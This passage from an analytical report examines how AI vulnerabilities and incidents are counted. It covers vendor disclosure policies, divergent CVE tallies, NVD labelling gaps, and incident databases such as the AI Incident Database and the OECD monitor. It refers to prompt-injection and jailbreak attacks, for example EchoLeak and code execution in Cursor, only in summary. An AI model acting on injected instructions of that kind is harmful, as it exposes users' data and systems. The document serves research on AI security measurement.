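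The two versions of the paper have the same figures for companies. The summary on the conference's website, titled *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compares them with 320 incidents and 260 academic articles, while the summary of *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* gives 1,130 incidents and 359 articles. Both use the same data, but the larger figures are from before the researchers filtered it and the smaller ones are from after. The conclusions differ more. One summary says companies "may" address AI flaws later than researchers do, while the other says their policies have lagged behind.

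Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. They called 46 "proactive" for explaining how to report AI flaws, 115 "silent" for having policies that did not address AI, and 103 "restrictive". The last label is misleading, because 96 of those companies had no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had such a policy but fixed a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code. It later declined to pay for a report because its programme excluded certain prompt injections. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) includes this reply and three others to the same research. OpenAI considered the content of prompts and responses out of scope unless it also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an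 open-source AI agent, closed the report and said that prompt injection alone did not merit a CVE number unless it bypassed a separate control, such as a sandbox. Only Cline, which makes a coding assistant, said it would consider changing its product.

### Why companies turn reports away

The most common reason companies gave in their policies for excluding flaws was a lack of demonstrable impact, followed by the argument that the model was behaving as expected. Some said that a problem could not be reproduced reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because preventing them completely may be infeasible. It also argued that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and directs such reports to a separate channel. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly.

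This argument has some merit. As Piao and colleagues point out, a spell-checker will improve the spelling of an abusive letter, and nobody can report that as a bug. Similarly, a model that can write a persuasive advertisement can write a persuasive scam. But Piao and colleagues also worry that companies sell products they admit they cannot fully fix. The argument is also weaker when someone other than the user is harmed. EchoLeak exploited a feature, Copilot's ability to read email, but Microsoft still treated the result as a vulnerability.

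Anthropic expanded its bounty programme to cover jailbreaks. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that only invited researchers could take part and that companies often redirect reports about content and misuse to separate channels. Such reports rarely lead to public records, so a vulnerability database may list few jailbreaks even if people have found many.

Payment may also influence what researchers look for. Of 33 bounty programmes that accepted AI flaws and published their rewards, 20 paid the same for them as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. A researcher who needs the money has a reason to look for flaws that give access to customer data, which companies almost always accept, rather than for another jailbreak.

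### Comparing policies, papers and incidents

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with what academics study and what the public reports. They classified 260 papers on AI security and safety from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. From the 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database in December 2024, they selected about 320 that involved the companies whose policies mentioned AI.

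Academics usually published attacks before companies explicitly accepted reports of them. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. This gap overstates how long the industry ignored the problem, because companies can deal with a flaw before they write it into a policy. Proofpoint's filter, for example, had a CVE record for model extraction in 2020.

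The timing for prompt injection is less certain. The study gives both March and June 2020 as the date when Asana, a project-management company, decided to accept such reports. Both dates look too early, because the name "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022. The researchers reconstructed past policies from archived web pages and the change logs of bounty platforms, so a dating error seems more likely than a policy that early.

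The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70% of AI mentions in policies, compared with 46% of the papers and 45% of the incidents. The researchers read this as a sign that companies were slow, but the same pattern would appear if companies wrote policies only once they had AI products to cover.

The three sources also cover different subjects. Attacks on the models themselves, such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and model extraction, make up over half of the papers, and companies usually accept reports of them. In the incident data, discrimination and toxic content account for 26%, failures and limitations of AI systems for 25%, and misinformation for 15%. Model theft and adversarial examples make up less than 10%.

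The scarcity of model theft in the AI Incident Database doesn't show that attackers seldom steal models. The database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist answer than a copied model, which the owner may never notice. The database also collects harms of every kind, while the papers come from security conferences, so some of the disagreement between the sources comes from what each was designed to collect.

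### The argument for separate AI reporting

Bieringer and colleagues go further than the companies. They argue that efforts to adapt ordinary reporting to AI security are "doomed to fail" because AI systems differ from other software in several ways:

- Outsiders often need the model and its data to confirm a flaw, but companies keep both secret to protect their intellectual property.
- The weaknesses are mostly known already and affect almost every model, so another report that a model can be fooled adds little.
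- An attack can succeed or fail with each query, so the number of incidents could become far too large for procedures designed around occasional, serious events.
- Developers often have no reliable fix. A deadline that gives them 90 days to repair a flaw before publication makes little sense if they can't repair it at all.
- The cause may lie in the training data, a reused model or the code, and it can be impossible to prove which.
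- The same error matters more in some products than in others. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.
- AI attacks and ordinary attacks can have the same result. A thief can copy a model by querying it or by stealing the file, and a report that mentions only the stolen model doesn't reveal which defence failed.

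One proposal is that reports should focus on the weaknesses attackers actually exploit, rather than on all those that exist. If a company cannot share its model, it could identify the cause of an attack and reproduce it on a public model. An independent body would oversee the reporting.

Others think existing practice can be extended. Dempsey and Andy Grotto recommend applying established disclosure policies to AI in their working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, which Dempsey introduced in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that this would make organisations more aware of weaknesses they overlook. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, prefer a specialised process modelled on the existing system.

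Aim reported EchoLeak privately, Microsoft changed its service, and both then published, much as they would have for an ordinary flaw. "Doomed to fail" is therefore too strong for flaws in applications. Bieringer and colleagues are more convincing about weaknesses like VU#425163, which have no single supplier to notify and no repair to wait for.

One proposal for attacks without a fix is "disclosure datasets", in which companies would collect harmful inputs and publish them in batches, giving developers time to strengthen other defences. This could reveal attacks that never reach a vulnerability database. But unless companies also recorded when they saw each input, months of attacks would share a single publication date.

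## Published counts of AI vulnerabilities, from four to more than 6,000

A CVE record does not have to state whether the flaw concerns AI, so anyone counting AI vulnerabilities must decide which records to include, and people decide very differently. *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (Jordan, 2025) counted four AI-related records for 2024, while *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counted 1,583. Jordan writes for Fluency Security, which sells security monitoring software. Girnus and colleagues work for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro.

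*FLARE-AI*, the proposal for a flaw-reporting system, mentions "only two ML-related CVEs recorded to date". *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), an AISec workshop paper, classed about 1.57% of some 128,000 records as relevant to AI. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, from the security monitoring company Expel, gives a total of more than 1,250. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's advisories instead of the CVE catalogue and found 295.

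| Source | Total | Period | Method | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLARE-AI* | 2 | Up to 2026 | Two cited examples | Flaws related to machine learning |
| Jordan | 4, then 13 | 2024, then part of 2025 | Search of the NVD | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 | January 2025 to January 2026 | Keywords | GitHub advisories that mention language models or related tools |
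| Expel | Over 1,250 | Up to 2026 | Product list | Flaws in the products of 50 AI vendors |
| Maugeri | About 2,010 | 2021 to 2025 | Language-model classifier | Attacks on AI, and ordinary flaws in AI supply-chain software |
| Girnus and colleagues | 6,086 | 2018 to 2025 | Keywords, then a language-model check | Flaws that affect AI systems, including graphics drivers |

The figure of two cannot be a real total. The two records are the Proofpoint email filter flaw and a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The figure appears in an appendix, in a sentence about how little the CVE process uses MITRE's ATLAS. Expel tracks 82 records for LangChain alone, according to the summary on its page, or 55, according to the detailed section.

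All four of Jordan's records for 2024 concern prompt injection, compared with only three of the 13 for 2025, which include EchoLeak. (The accompanying list has 14 CVE numbers because one row holds two.) Jordan takes this change as a sign that problems are moving from models to the software around them, but the 2025 list also seems to follow a looser standard. It includes a flaw in the way BentoML, a tool for running models, loads untrusted data. Jordan's 2024 list leaves out a flaw of the same kind from that year, in a Hugging Face library, that Expel includes.

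Jordan wrote the article partly to dispute a much higher count from Wallarm, which had reported more than 400 AI vulnerabilities for 2024. Wallarm sells security for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to Jordan, the company had counted almost any flaw connected with an API, whether or not a model was involved.

TrendAI's total is so large mainly because it includes hardware. Of its 6,086 records, 3,127 concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. Many of those drivers also run on computers people use for games or video editing. Without this category, the total would be 2,959.

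The yearly figures rise from 178 in 2018 to 2,130 in 2025, including a jump from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021. Girnus and colleagues call that jump artificial because it came from Google's audits of its machine-learning framework TensorFlow. They regard the 34.6% rise in 2025 as real because it spans many kinds of product. That spread rules out a single audit as the cause, but people may have been searching harder for flaws in all of them. They also note that Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, and that recorded flaws usually surge after the contest adds a new type of product.

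They also conclude from the growing share of flaws in applications that "attackers are following AI adoption into production". The CVE catalogue cannot show this, because most people who find and disclose flaws are not attackers.

People soon repeat totals like these without their definitions. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* presents TrendAI's figures for 2025 as the number of AI-related CVE records that "the industry recorded". The industry recorded 48,164 flaws that year, and TrendAI classified 2,130 of them as AI-related.

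### Ordinary flaws in AI software and attacks on AI

Maugeri separated two things that most other totals combine. The percentages in the study's abstract convert into approximate numbers of records as follows:

- AI-relevant records: 1.57% of 128,000, or about 2,010.
- Ordinary flaws in AI supply-chain software, such as the libraries and tools that developers use to build AI products: 1.05%, or about 1,340.
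- Flaws that allow attacks on the AI itself, which Maugeri calls "Adversarial AI": 0.52%, or about 670.

Two-thirds of the AI-relevant records describe familiar programming errors. NVIDIA wants CVE numbers for frameworks and applications but not for the statistical behaviour of models, so it would accept most of these records and might dispute many of the remaining 670. Jordan's list for 2024, by contrast, contains only prompt injection. Two people could each count only what they consider "real" AI vulnerabilities and have hardly any records in common.

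Several language-model agents assigned the labels using an actor-critic pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. They sorted each record into one of three categories (not AI, AI supply chain or Adversarial AI) and then matched the adversarial ones to a NIST list of attack types. The critic can catch careless mistakes, but it is not an independent check, because both agents may misread the same vague description. Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate.

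Because AI-relevant records are so rare, even a small error rate could badly inflate the count. If the system wrongly labelled one in 200 of the roughly 126,000 other records as AI-relevant, it would add about 630 false matches, almost as many as the whole Adversarial AI category contains.

TrendAI classed 3,383 of 118,996 records from 2021 to 2024 as AI-related, or 2.8%, compared with Maugeri's 1.57% for a similar period. Both used language models to sort the same catalogue. The difference is probably more because TrendAI included graphics hardware than because of the quality of either system, but neither published enough detail to settle this.

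Maugeri also reports that more Adversarial AI flaws have been disclosed since 2024. The increase fits the spread of AI products, but companies also began accepting reports of such flaws at about that time. Maugeri recommends adding sources beyond the CVE catalogue, such as the full text of advisories, because many CVE descriptions are too short to show what role a model played.

### How each search method goes wrong

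The simplest method is to list the products that count as AI and collect every flaw in them. Of the ten products Expel describes in detail, n8n has the most records, with 161. It automates office tasks and can connect to language models, but a flaw in its login page would count just as much as a prompt injection. A list of AI vendors can miss an AI assistant added to an accounting program. Lists also need constant maintenance. Expel's page gives two different totals for OpenClaw and two for LangChain.

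A keyword search can find products missing from a prepared list. Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories for general terms such as "llm" and "gpt", and for names such as "claude", "mistral" and "chroma". They found 295 advisories and read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. Of the advisories, 226 affected packages built around language models, 34 affected packages often used with them, and 35, or 12%, affected unrelated packages and were wrongly included. It is harder to know how many advisories the search missed, because an advisory for an AI tool may describe only the coding error.

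The structured part of a GitHub advisory has no field for the involvement of a language model, so it would not have helped. The weakness class does not help much either. The 295 advisories had 99 different classes, and the most common were old ones, such as code injection and unsafe data loading. An advisory for spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software, is correctly classed as code injection, but this does not indicate that the attack passes through a prompt template.

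To see what the classes left out, two of the researchers independently read 100 of the advisories and sorted them by OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. They found that 18% involved prompt injection and 20% involved "excessive agency", where a model has more power to act than it needs. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76. If the classes assigned to these 100 advisories were as conventional as those in the wider set, a search for only CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, would have missed most of the prompt-injection cases among them.

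A language model can judge a record's context from its description, but its mistakes are hard to spot in a total. TrendAI selected records by keyword and then had a language model check them. It counts 102 flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools, and dates 95 of them to 2025 and none to 2024. The other seven would have to be older, but Anthropic only introduced the protocol in November 2024. They may be matches for an older meaning of "MCP", or the report's figures may be wrong. Under "verification", TrendAI states that all the figures came directly from its database, which confirms the arithmetic but not that the records were labeled correctly.

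CVE-2025-6398 is a good test of all four methods. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6398* (2025), describes a flaw in AI Suite 3, an ASUS utility for adjusting motherboard settings such as fan speeds. A crafted input makes one of the utility's drivers use an empty memory reference, which can crash the computer. Nothing in the record concerns an AI model, but Jordan's list includes it as a flaw in "an AI support tool".

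- A search for the keyword "AI" finds the record because of the product's name. The narrower keywords that Shifat and colleagues published would not.
- A product list includes it only if the person who wrote the list thought that AI Suite was an AI product.
- Its weakness class, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6398* (2025) gives as CWE-476, "NULL Pointer Dereference", correctly suggests an ordinary flaw. But the same error in TensorFlow would have the same class.
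- A language model has little to go on, because the description never explains what the program does. It has to guess from the name or already know the product.

Whether this record counts also depends on the definition. If ASUS used an AI model to choose the fan speeds, a count of flaws in AI products would have to include the record, even though the error in the driver would be the same. One doubtful record barely changes TrendAI's total, but it makes up 8% of Jordan's total for 2025.

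### Vulnerability records counted as incidents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a top-ten list of the main risks of language-model applications, ranked by a vote of practitioners. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared the vote with a collection of 7,714 "incidents". Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, though their analysis is not an official OWASP publication.

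Usable labels were obtained for 6,639 of the records. Of these records, 6,297 came from the CVE catalogue, GitHub's advisories and OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of harms and controversies involving AI. About 95% of the "incidents" are therefore vulnerability records.

Lambros and Wilson ranked types of risk and did not plot the total over time, but the word "incident" would badly mislead anyone who did. Suppose the vulnerability records in such a collection grew by 34.6% in a year, as TrendAI's count did in 2025, while the number of harm reports stayed the same. The total would rise by 33% with no additional attacks. The distortion would be greater for 2021, when Google audited its own TensorFlow software for flaws and TrendAI's count nearly tripled, because those audits would look like a wave of attacks.

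The same flaw can also appear in the CVE catalogue, GitHub's advisories and OSV. Lambros and Wilson published their labels with internal numbers instead of the original identifiers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the collection counts some flaws more than once.

Of the labeled records, 2,394 (36%) are out of scope because they have nothing to do with language models. At least 2,052 of these must be vulnerability records, since the collection contains only 342 harm reports. The researchers searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords, so many of these records are probably ordinary flaws whose descriptions happen to mention AI. The researchers describe the out-of-scope records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition, but that cannot be true of most of them.

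Three language models voted on the type of risk in each record. One of the researchers then reviewed 1,200 records, first without seeing the votes. The researcher's first judgment differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, and in the final decision the researcher overruled the consensus in 553 cases. The models were right about 93% of the records they labelled as prompt injection, but only 13% of those they labelled as weaknesses in vector databases, which store text in a form that a model can search by meaning.

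Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to correct the counts for such errors. In simplified form:

corrected count = labelled records × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the models found. If the models labelled 100 records as vector-database weaknesses, with a precision of 13% and a recall of 50%, the corrected count would be 100 × 0.13 ÷ 0.5 = 26. When recall is low, a small change in it changes the result a lot. For harm reports in 16 of the 20 risk categories, the researchers had no measurement of recall and assumed it was roughly 1%, so each correct label could count as about a hundred cases.

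The corrected ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' vote. The agreement score was 0.20, with a plausible range from −0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but twelfth in the records. Misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote but second in the records, mainly because of the harm reports and possibly in part because of the assumption about recall.

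Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low because defences stop most attempts, leaving few successful attacks to report. But a vulnerability can be recorded without a successful attack. The low rank could equally reflect companies refusing prompt injection reports, or fixing the flaws in hosted services without publishing anything.

They nevertheless call the experts' ranking robust. In their main test, four language models relabeled the records that a person had reviewed. None did better than the original classifier, whose ranking closely matched the one based on the reviewer's labels (a correlation of 0.918, where 1 means identical order). This test checks the ranking drawn from the records, not the one drawn from the vote. Three of the four models had also cast the original votes. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model might do better. The reviewer was one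 of the researchers, and nobody else has checked the labels.

The final list changed little, partly because the researchers gave the vote, from about 29 people, a weight of 75%. The records had the other 25%, which was too little to overturn the list. Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information ranked highest, and excessive agency moved up into the middle group. The official list, which OWASP published in August 2026, has the same broad order.

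### The labels that the NVD no longer adds

Several of these methods depend on labels that someone has to add to each record. A search by weakness class needs the class, a product search works best with a machine-readable product name, and a count of severe flaws needs scores. For years the NVD's staff added all three to nearly every record, but they fell behind in early 2024. According to *From Description to Score* (2025), the NVD published 40,009 records in 2024, over 38% more than in 2023, and many had no score or an inconsistent description.

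In April 2026, NIST (2026), which runs the NVD, announced that it could not clear the backlog. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST staff enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year but still about 6,000 fewer than the 48,164 new records that TrendAI counted for the year. The NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

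The policy of enriching only exploited flaws and those in federal or critical software took effect on 15 April 2026. NIST made three other changes that affect counts:

- It moved the whole backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's KEV catalogue, because the NVD had always dealt with those first.
- It no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organisation that issued the CVE number has already provided one.
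- It re-examines an enriched record after a change only if it knows that the change materially affects the labels.

Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, which helps an administrator worried about one flaw but not a researcher who needs thousands of labels.

The NVD has added nothing to the ASUS record, which has a severity score and a weakness class only because ASUS supplied them. OpenCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-6398* (2025), gives its NVD status as "Awaiting Analysis", and under the new policy, records left in the backlog from that time became "Not Scheduled". A small open-source AI project may not supply a score or a class, and its software is less likely than a widely used operating system to meet the NVD's criteria. The missing labels could therefore be concentrated among the newer AI tools that researchers most want to count.

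It is less clear how much has been lost so far. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) used a copy of the NVD's data from October 2026, in which 94.4% of valid records from 2024 had a usable description, a severity score and a specific weakness class. This suggests that much of the gap from 2024 has since closed, though not necessarily through the work of the NVD's own staff, because its data can include labels from other organisations.

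Analysts can also lose labels in their own databases. TrendAI had severity scores for only 3,257 of its 6,086 AI records and weakness classes for 664. The NVD's backlog cannot explain most of this, because TrendAI's records go back to 2018, when the NVD still labelled nearly everything. TrendAI's report counts one severe AI flaw among the 178 from 2018 and 641 among the 2,130 from 2025. This difference is more likely due to missing scores for many older records than to a sudden loss of safety. The report's ranking of AI weaknesses has the same problem. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, comes first with 62 records, but nearly nine in ten AI records had no weakness class.

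Researchers fill such gaps in two main ways, and both can alter a trend. One is to take scores from whoever provides them. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in vulnerability research, uses the score from the organisation that issued the CVE number, then CISA's if there is none, and then the NVD's. By this method, the share of flaws rated high or critical rose from 38% in 2023 to 57% between July and October 2026. The calculation uses the same set of issuing organisations throughout, so newcomers with stricter or looser standards cannot explain the rise, but the same organisations may now give higher scores to similar flaws. The gap between Microsoft's and the NVD's scores for EchoLeak shows how much the choice of scorer can matter.

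The other way is to have a model predict the missing labels. Dixit and colleagues trained a small language model on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. It chose the right severity level for 69.9% and the right weakness class for 70.9%. However, it rated 7,568 flaws as critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD's data. A chart that switched from human to predicted labels in April 2026 could therefore show a false surge in critical flaws.

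The model did especially badly with rare classes, correctly labeling only 7% of 3,023 records whose classes were outside the 100 most common in its training data. CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, did not exist in 2022 or 2023, so the model could not have learned it from the NVD's labels for those years. It would probably label prompt injection flaws as older types of injection.

NIST hopes that automation will eventually solve the problem. On 12 August 2026 it published a request for information with 30 questions about modernising the NVD. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST wants a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system and asked how the database should use AI. Replies were due by 13 October. Faster enrichment would restore scores and weakness classes, but neither shows whether a flaw involves a model. The database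 would need a new label and an agreed definition to make AI flaws easy to count.

Some respondents wanted changes well beyond the NVD. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a joint reply from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. Discussing the request with Infosecurity Magazine, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra welcomed the use of AI to find obscure flaws in source code but would not yet trust it to fix them in critical systems.

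## The AI Incident Database and counts based on press reports

Most of the "incidents" that Lambros and Wilson analysed were flaws. The best-known collections of actual events rely on news reports. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping that AI companies would learn from recorded failures as airlines learn from crashes. It opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm involving AI. The editors record what sources claim and do not investigate it themselves, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

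An editor stores the document as a "report", then searches for an existing incident entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor attaches the report to it, along with any later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the event. The March 2026 totals average about four reports per incident. A new entry needs a specific event, a harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way.

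A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A case qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database therefore rarely records attacks that a system's own defences stopped.

The guide's other rules on security cases are also strict:

| Case | Usual treatment |
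|---|---|
| A paper shows that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack | Issue, not incident |
| Researchers demonstrate an exploit that no attacker has used | Issue, not incident |
| Attackers trick a support chatbot into handing over accounts | Incident |
| An attack on a real target nearly succeeds but fails through outside intervention | Incident (near harm) |
| An ordinary access-control error exposes data from a company's AI programme | Outside the database's scope |

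An "issue" is a risk that has not yet led to a known harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of such submissions that did not fit the definition of an incident. EchoLeak would be an issue by this definition because no attacker is known to have used it. A flaw that an AI tool finds in ordinary software would not qualify as an incident either.

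Each entry also adds one to the total, however much harm it covers. One covers a Florida couple who lost $45,000 to a scammer posing as Elon Musk, and another covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor.

### Why there are two totals for 2025

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, uses the AI Incident Database and gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews used the same database but counted 346 incidents for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes (fake audio, images or video).

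The gap probably arose because the editors added more events from 2025 between the two snapshots. A difference in definition is unlikely to explain it, since both counts rest on the same editors' decisions. The trade magazine Voice&Data had reported 346 by 21 January 2026, and the editors kept adding 2025 events after that. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 108 entries added between the start of November 2025 and the end of January 2026, numbered 1254 to 1361. Entry 1328 concerns an event on 3 January, so the editors presumably created the higher-numbered entries after that date. Seventeen of those entries describe events from 2025, close to the gap of 16. The exact dates of the two snapshots would show whether this explanation is right.

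Over 40% of the additions in the same list are backfill, describing events from before the three months began. Twelve concern events from before 2025, including a deepfake video from an Indian election in February 2020, and another 33 concern events from January to October 2025. Because the database opened only in 2020, all its entries for earlier years are backfill too.

Stanford seems to have reused its 2024 figure from the previous year's AI Index, since RockCyber, a security company, quotes the same 233 from that edition. It did so even though the 108 new entries include seven from 2024. Reusing the figure probably makes the comparison fairer, because each total dates from within a few months of the end of its year, so events in both years had similar amounts of time to come to light. If Stanford had compared an updated total for 2024 with a fresh one for 2025, right-censoring would have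 made the growth look too small.

Harm did not necessarily rise by 55%. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that part of the increase reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, and only some of their stories reach the database. The guide warns that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented.

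The number of editors may also affect the count. The *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for February and March reports almost a hundred new entries, and the *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October reports 101. The editors added another 108 in the next three months. If they were working near their limit, the total would depend partly on how much time they had.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

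The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, relies on software instead of editors for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to actual harm and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening.
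2. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related groups a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They judge each group by its summary and then by its individual articles, and the most common label among the articles wins.
3. The software finds the ten existing events most similar to each new one, and a language model decides whether any of them match.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A report of an arrest two months after a scam could therefore count as a second incident, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would attach it to the first.

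The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database did for all of 2025. But some of the monitor's entries don't describe a particular event. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* is counted as one incident but is based on a survey by the security company Bitdefender, in which 59.2% of respondents reported AI-driven attempts to deceive staff over the past year. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) describes a trend. The AI Incident Database would normally class both as issues rather than incidents.

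In November 2024, the OECD also replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been reclassifying earlier events to match, but until it finishes, charts that span that date mix the two methods.

Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository curated by people. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and often dates an event only to the month or year.

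*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three collections, removed duplicates, and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The two curated collections together held 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. For incidents where the study had both the date the harm began and the date a database listed, the median gap between the two was 117 days. For a quarter of those incidents, the gap was 485 days or more, long enough to put an incident in the wrong year on a chart.

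Stanford notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend on press reports and would rise together if journalists wrote more about AI. A survey by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey does not rely on press reports. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers only organisations, so it would miss most scams against individuals.

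### How many entries are security incidents

In January 2026, Simon Mylius of the research group MIT FutureTech and colleagues released the AI Incident Tracker, which sorts incidents in the AI Incident Database by type of harm. It uses a language model to label each incident based on the attached reports. The labels cover the kind of risk, whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and how severe it was in each of 13 categories.

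The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other. It also acknowledges that some labels are probably wrong, that the underlying reports vary in detail and that voluntary submissions bias the sample. It therefore treats any trend as indicative until someone checks it by other means. Booth reported in January that the researchers had not yet fully validated the method.

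Percentages can mislead even when incidents are labeled correctly. In the tracker, the share of incidents that came from AI systems that were not capable or robust enough fell between 2021 and 2025. But that share would fall whenever reports of deepfakes grew faster than reports of these failures, even if the number of failures was rising.

The MIT classification has no single category for security incidents in the narrow sense, such as intrusions, data thefts and attacks on AI systems. It puts attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, and groups cyberattacks with weapons under "malicious actors". In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of 426 malicious-actor incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The other 97 were cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation and surveillance combined.

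These figures allow a rough ceiling. Allmendinger and colleagues put 43% of their 9,001 incidents in the malicious-actor category. If 23% of those were something other than fraud, as in the tracker, they would make up about 10% of all incidents, and cyberattacks would be only part of that. (Attacks on AI systems would come on top.)

The titles of the 108 entries added from November to January suggest a lower figure. Only two plainly describe intrusions. In one, a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, and in the other, a Japanese teenager allegedly used an AI-generated program to steal the data of 7.3 million customers. Six more are debatable, including a phishing campaign, a leak of images from cloud storage and a browser extension that harvested chatbot conversations. Security incidents therefore make up about 2% of the entries, or 7% if the debatable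 ones are counted. At those rates, roughly 7 to 27 of the 362 incidents in the 2025 total would be security incidents.

If the number of intrusions had doubled from 7 to 14, the total number of incidents would have risen by only 2%, which is less than the difference between the two published counts for that year. Deepfakes made up 52% of the incidents that Cybernews counted, so a wave of fake celebrity advertisements could raise the total sharply even if intrusions declined.

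The answer is very different if "security" includes every attack carried out with AI. Cybernews classed 132 of its 346 incidents (38%) as fraud. Using the tracker, Booth reported that incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other kind, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. These figures are evidence of more reported scams, but only weak evidence of whether attackers are breaking into more systems.

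Mylius is now working with the AI Incident Database and Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance. Health agencies have a similar problem, because the number of recorded infections depends on how many people get tested and how quickly laboratories report. They can correct recent totals for late reports and compare cases with the amount of testing. Researchers might be able to adjust AI incident counts in the same way, using the usual delay before an event enters the database and the amount of news coverage of AI, but estimating how many events nobody reported is harder.

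### Incidents compared with company filings

Companies know about incidents that journalists never hear of, so their disclosures might fill some of the gaps. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether these disclosures cover the kinds of harm that AI has caused.

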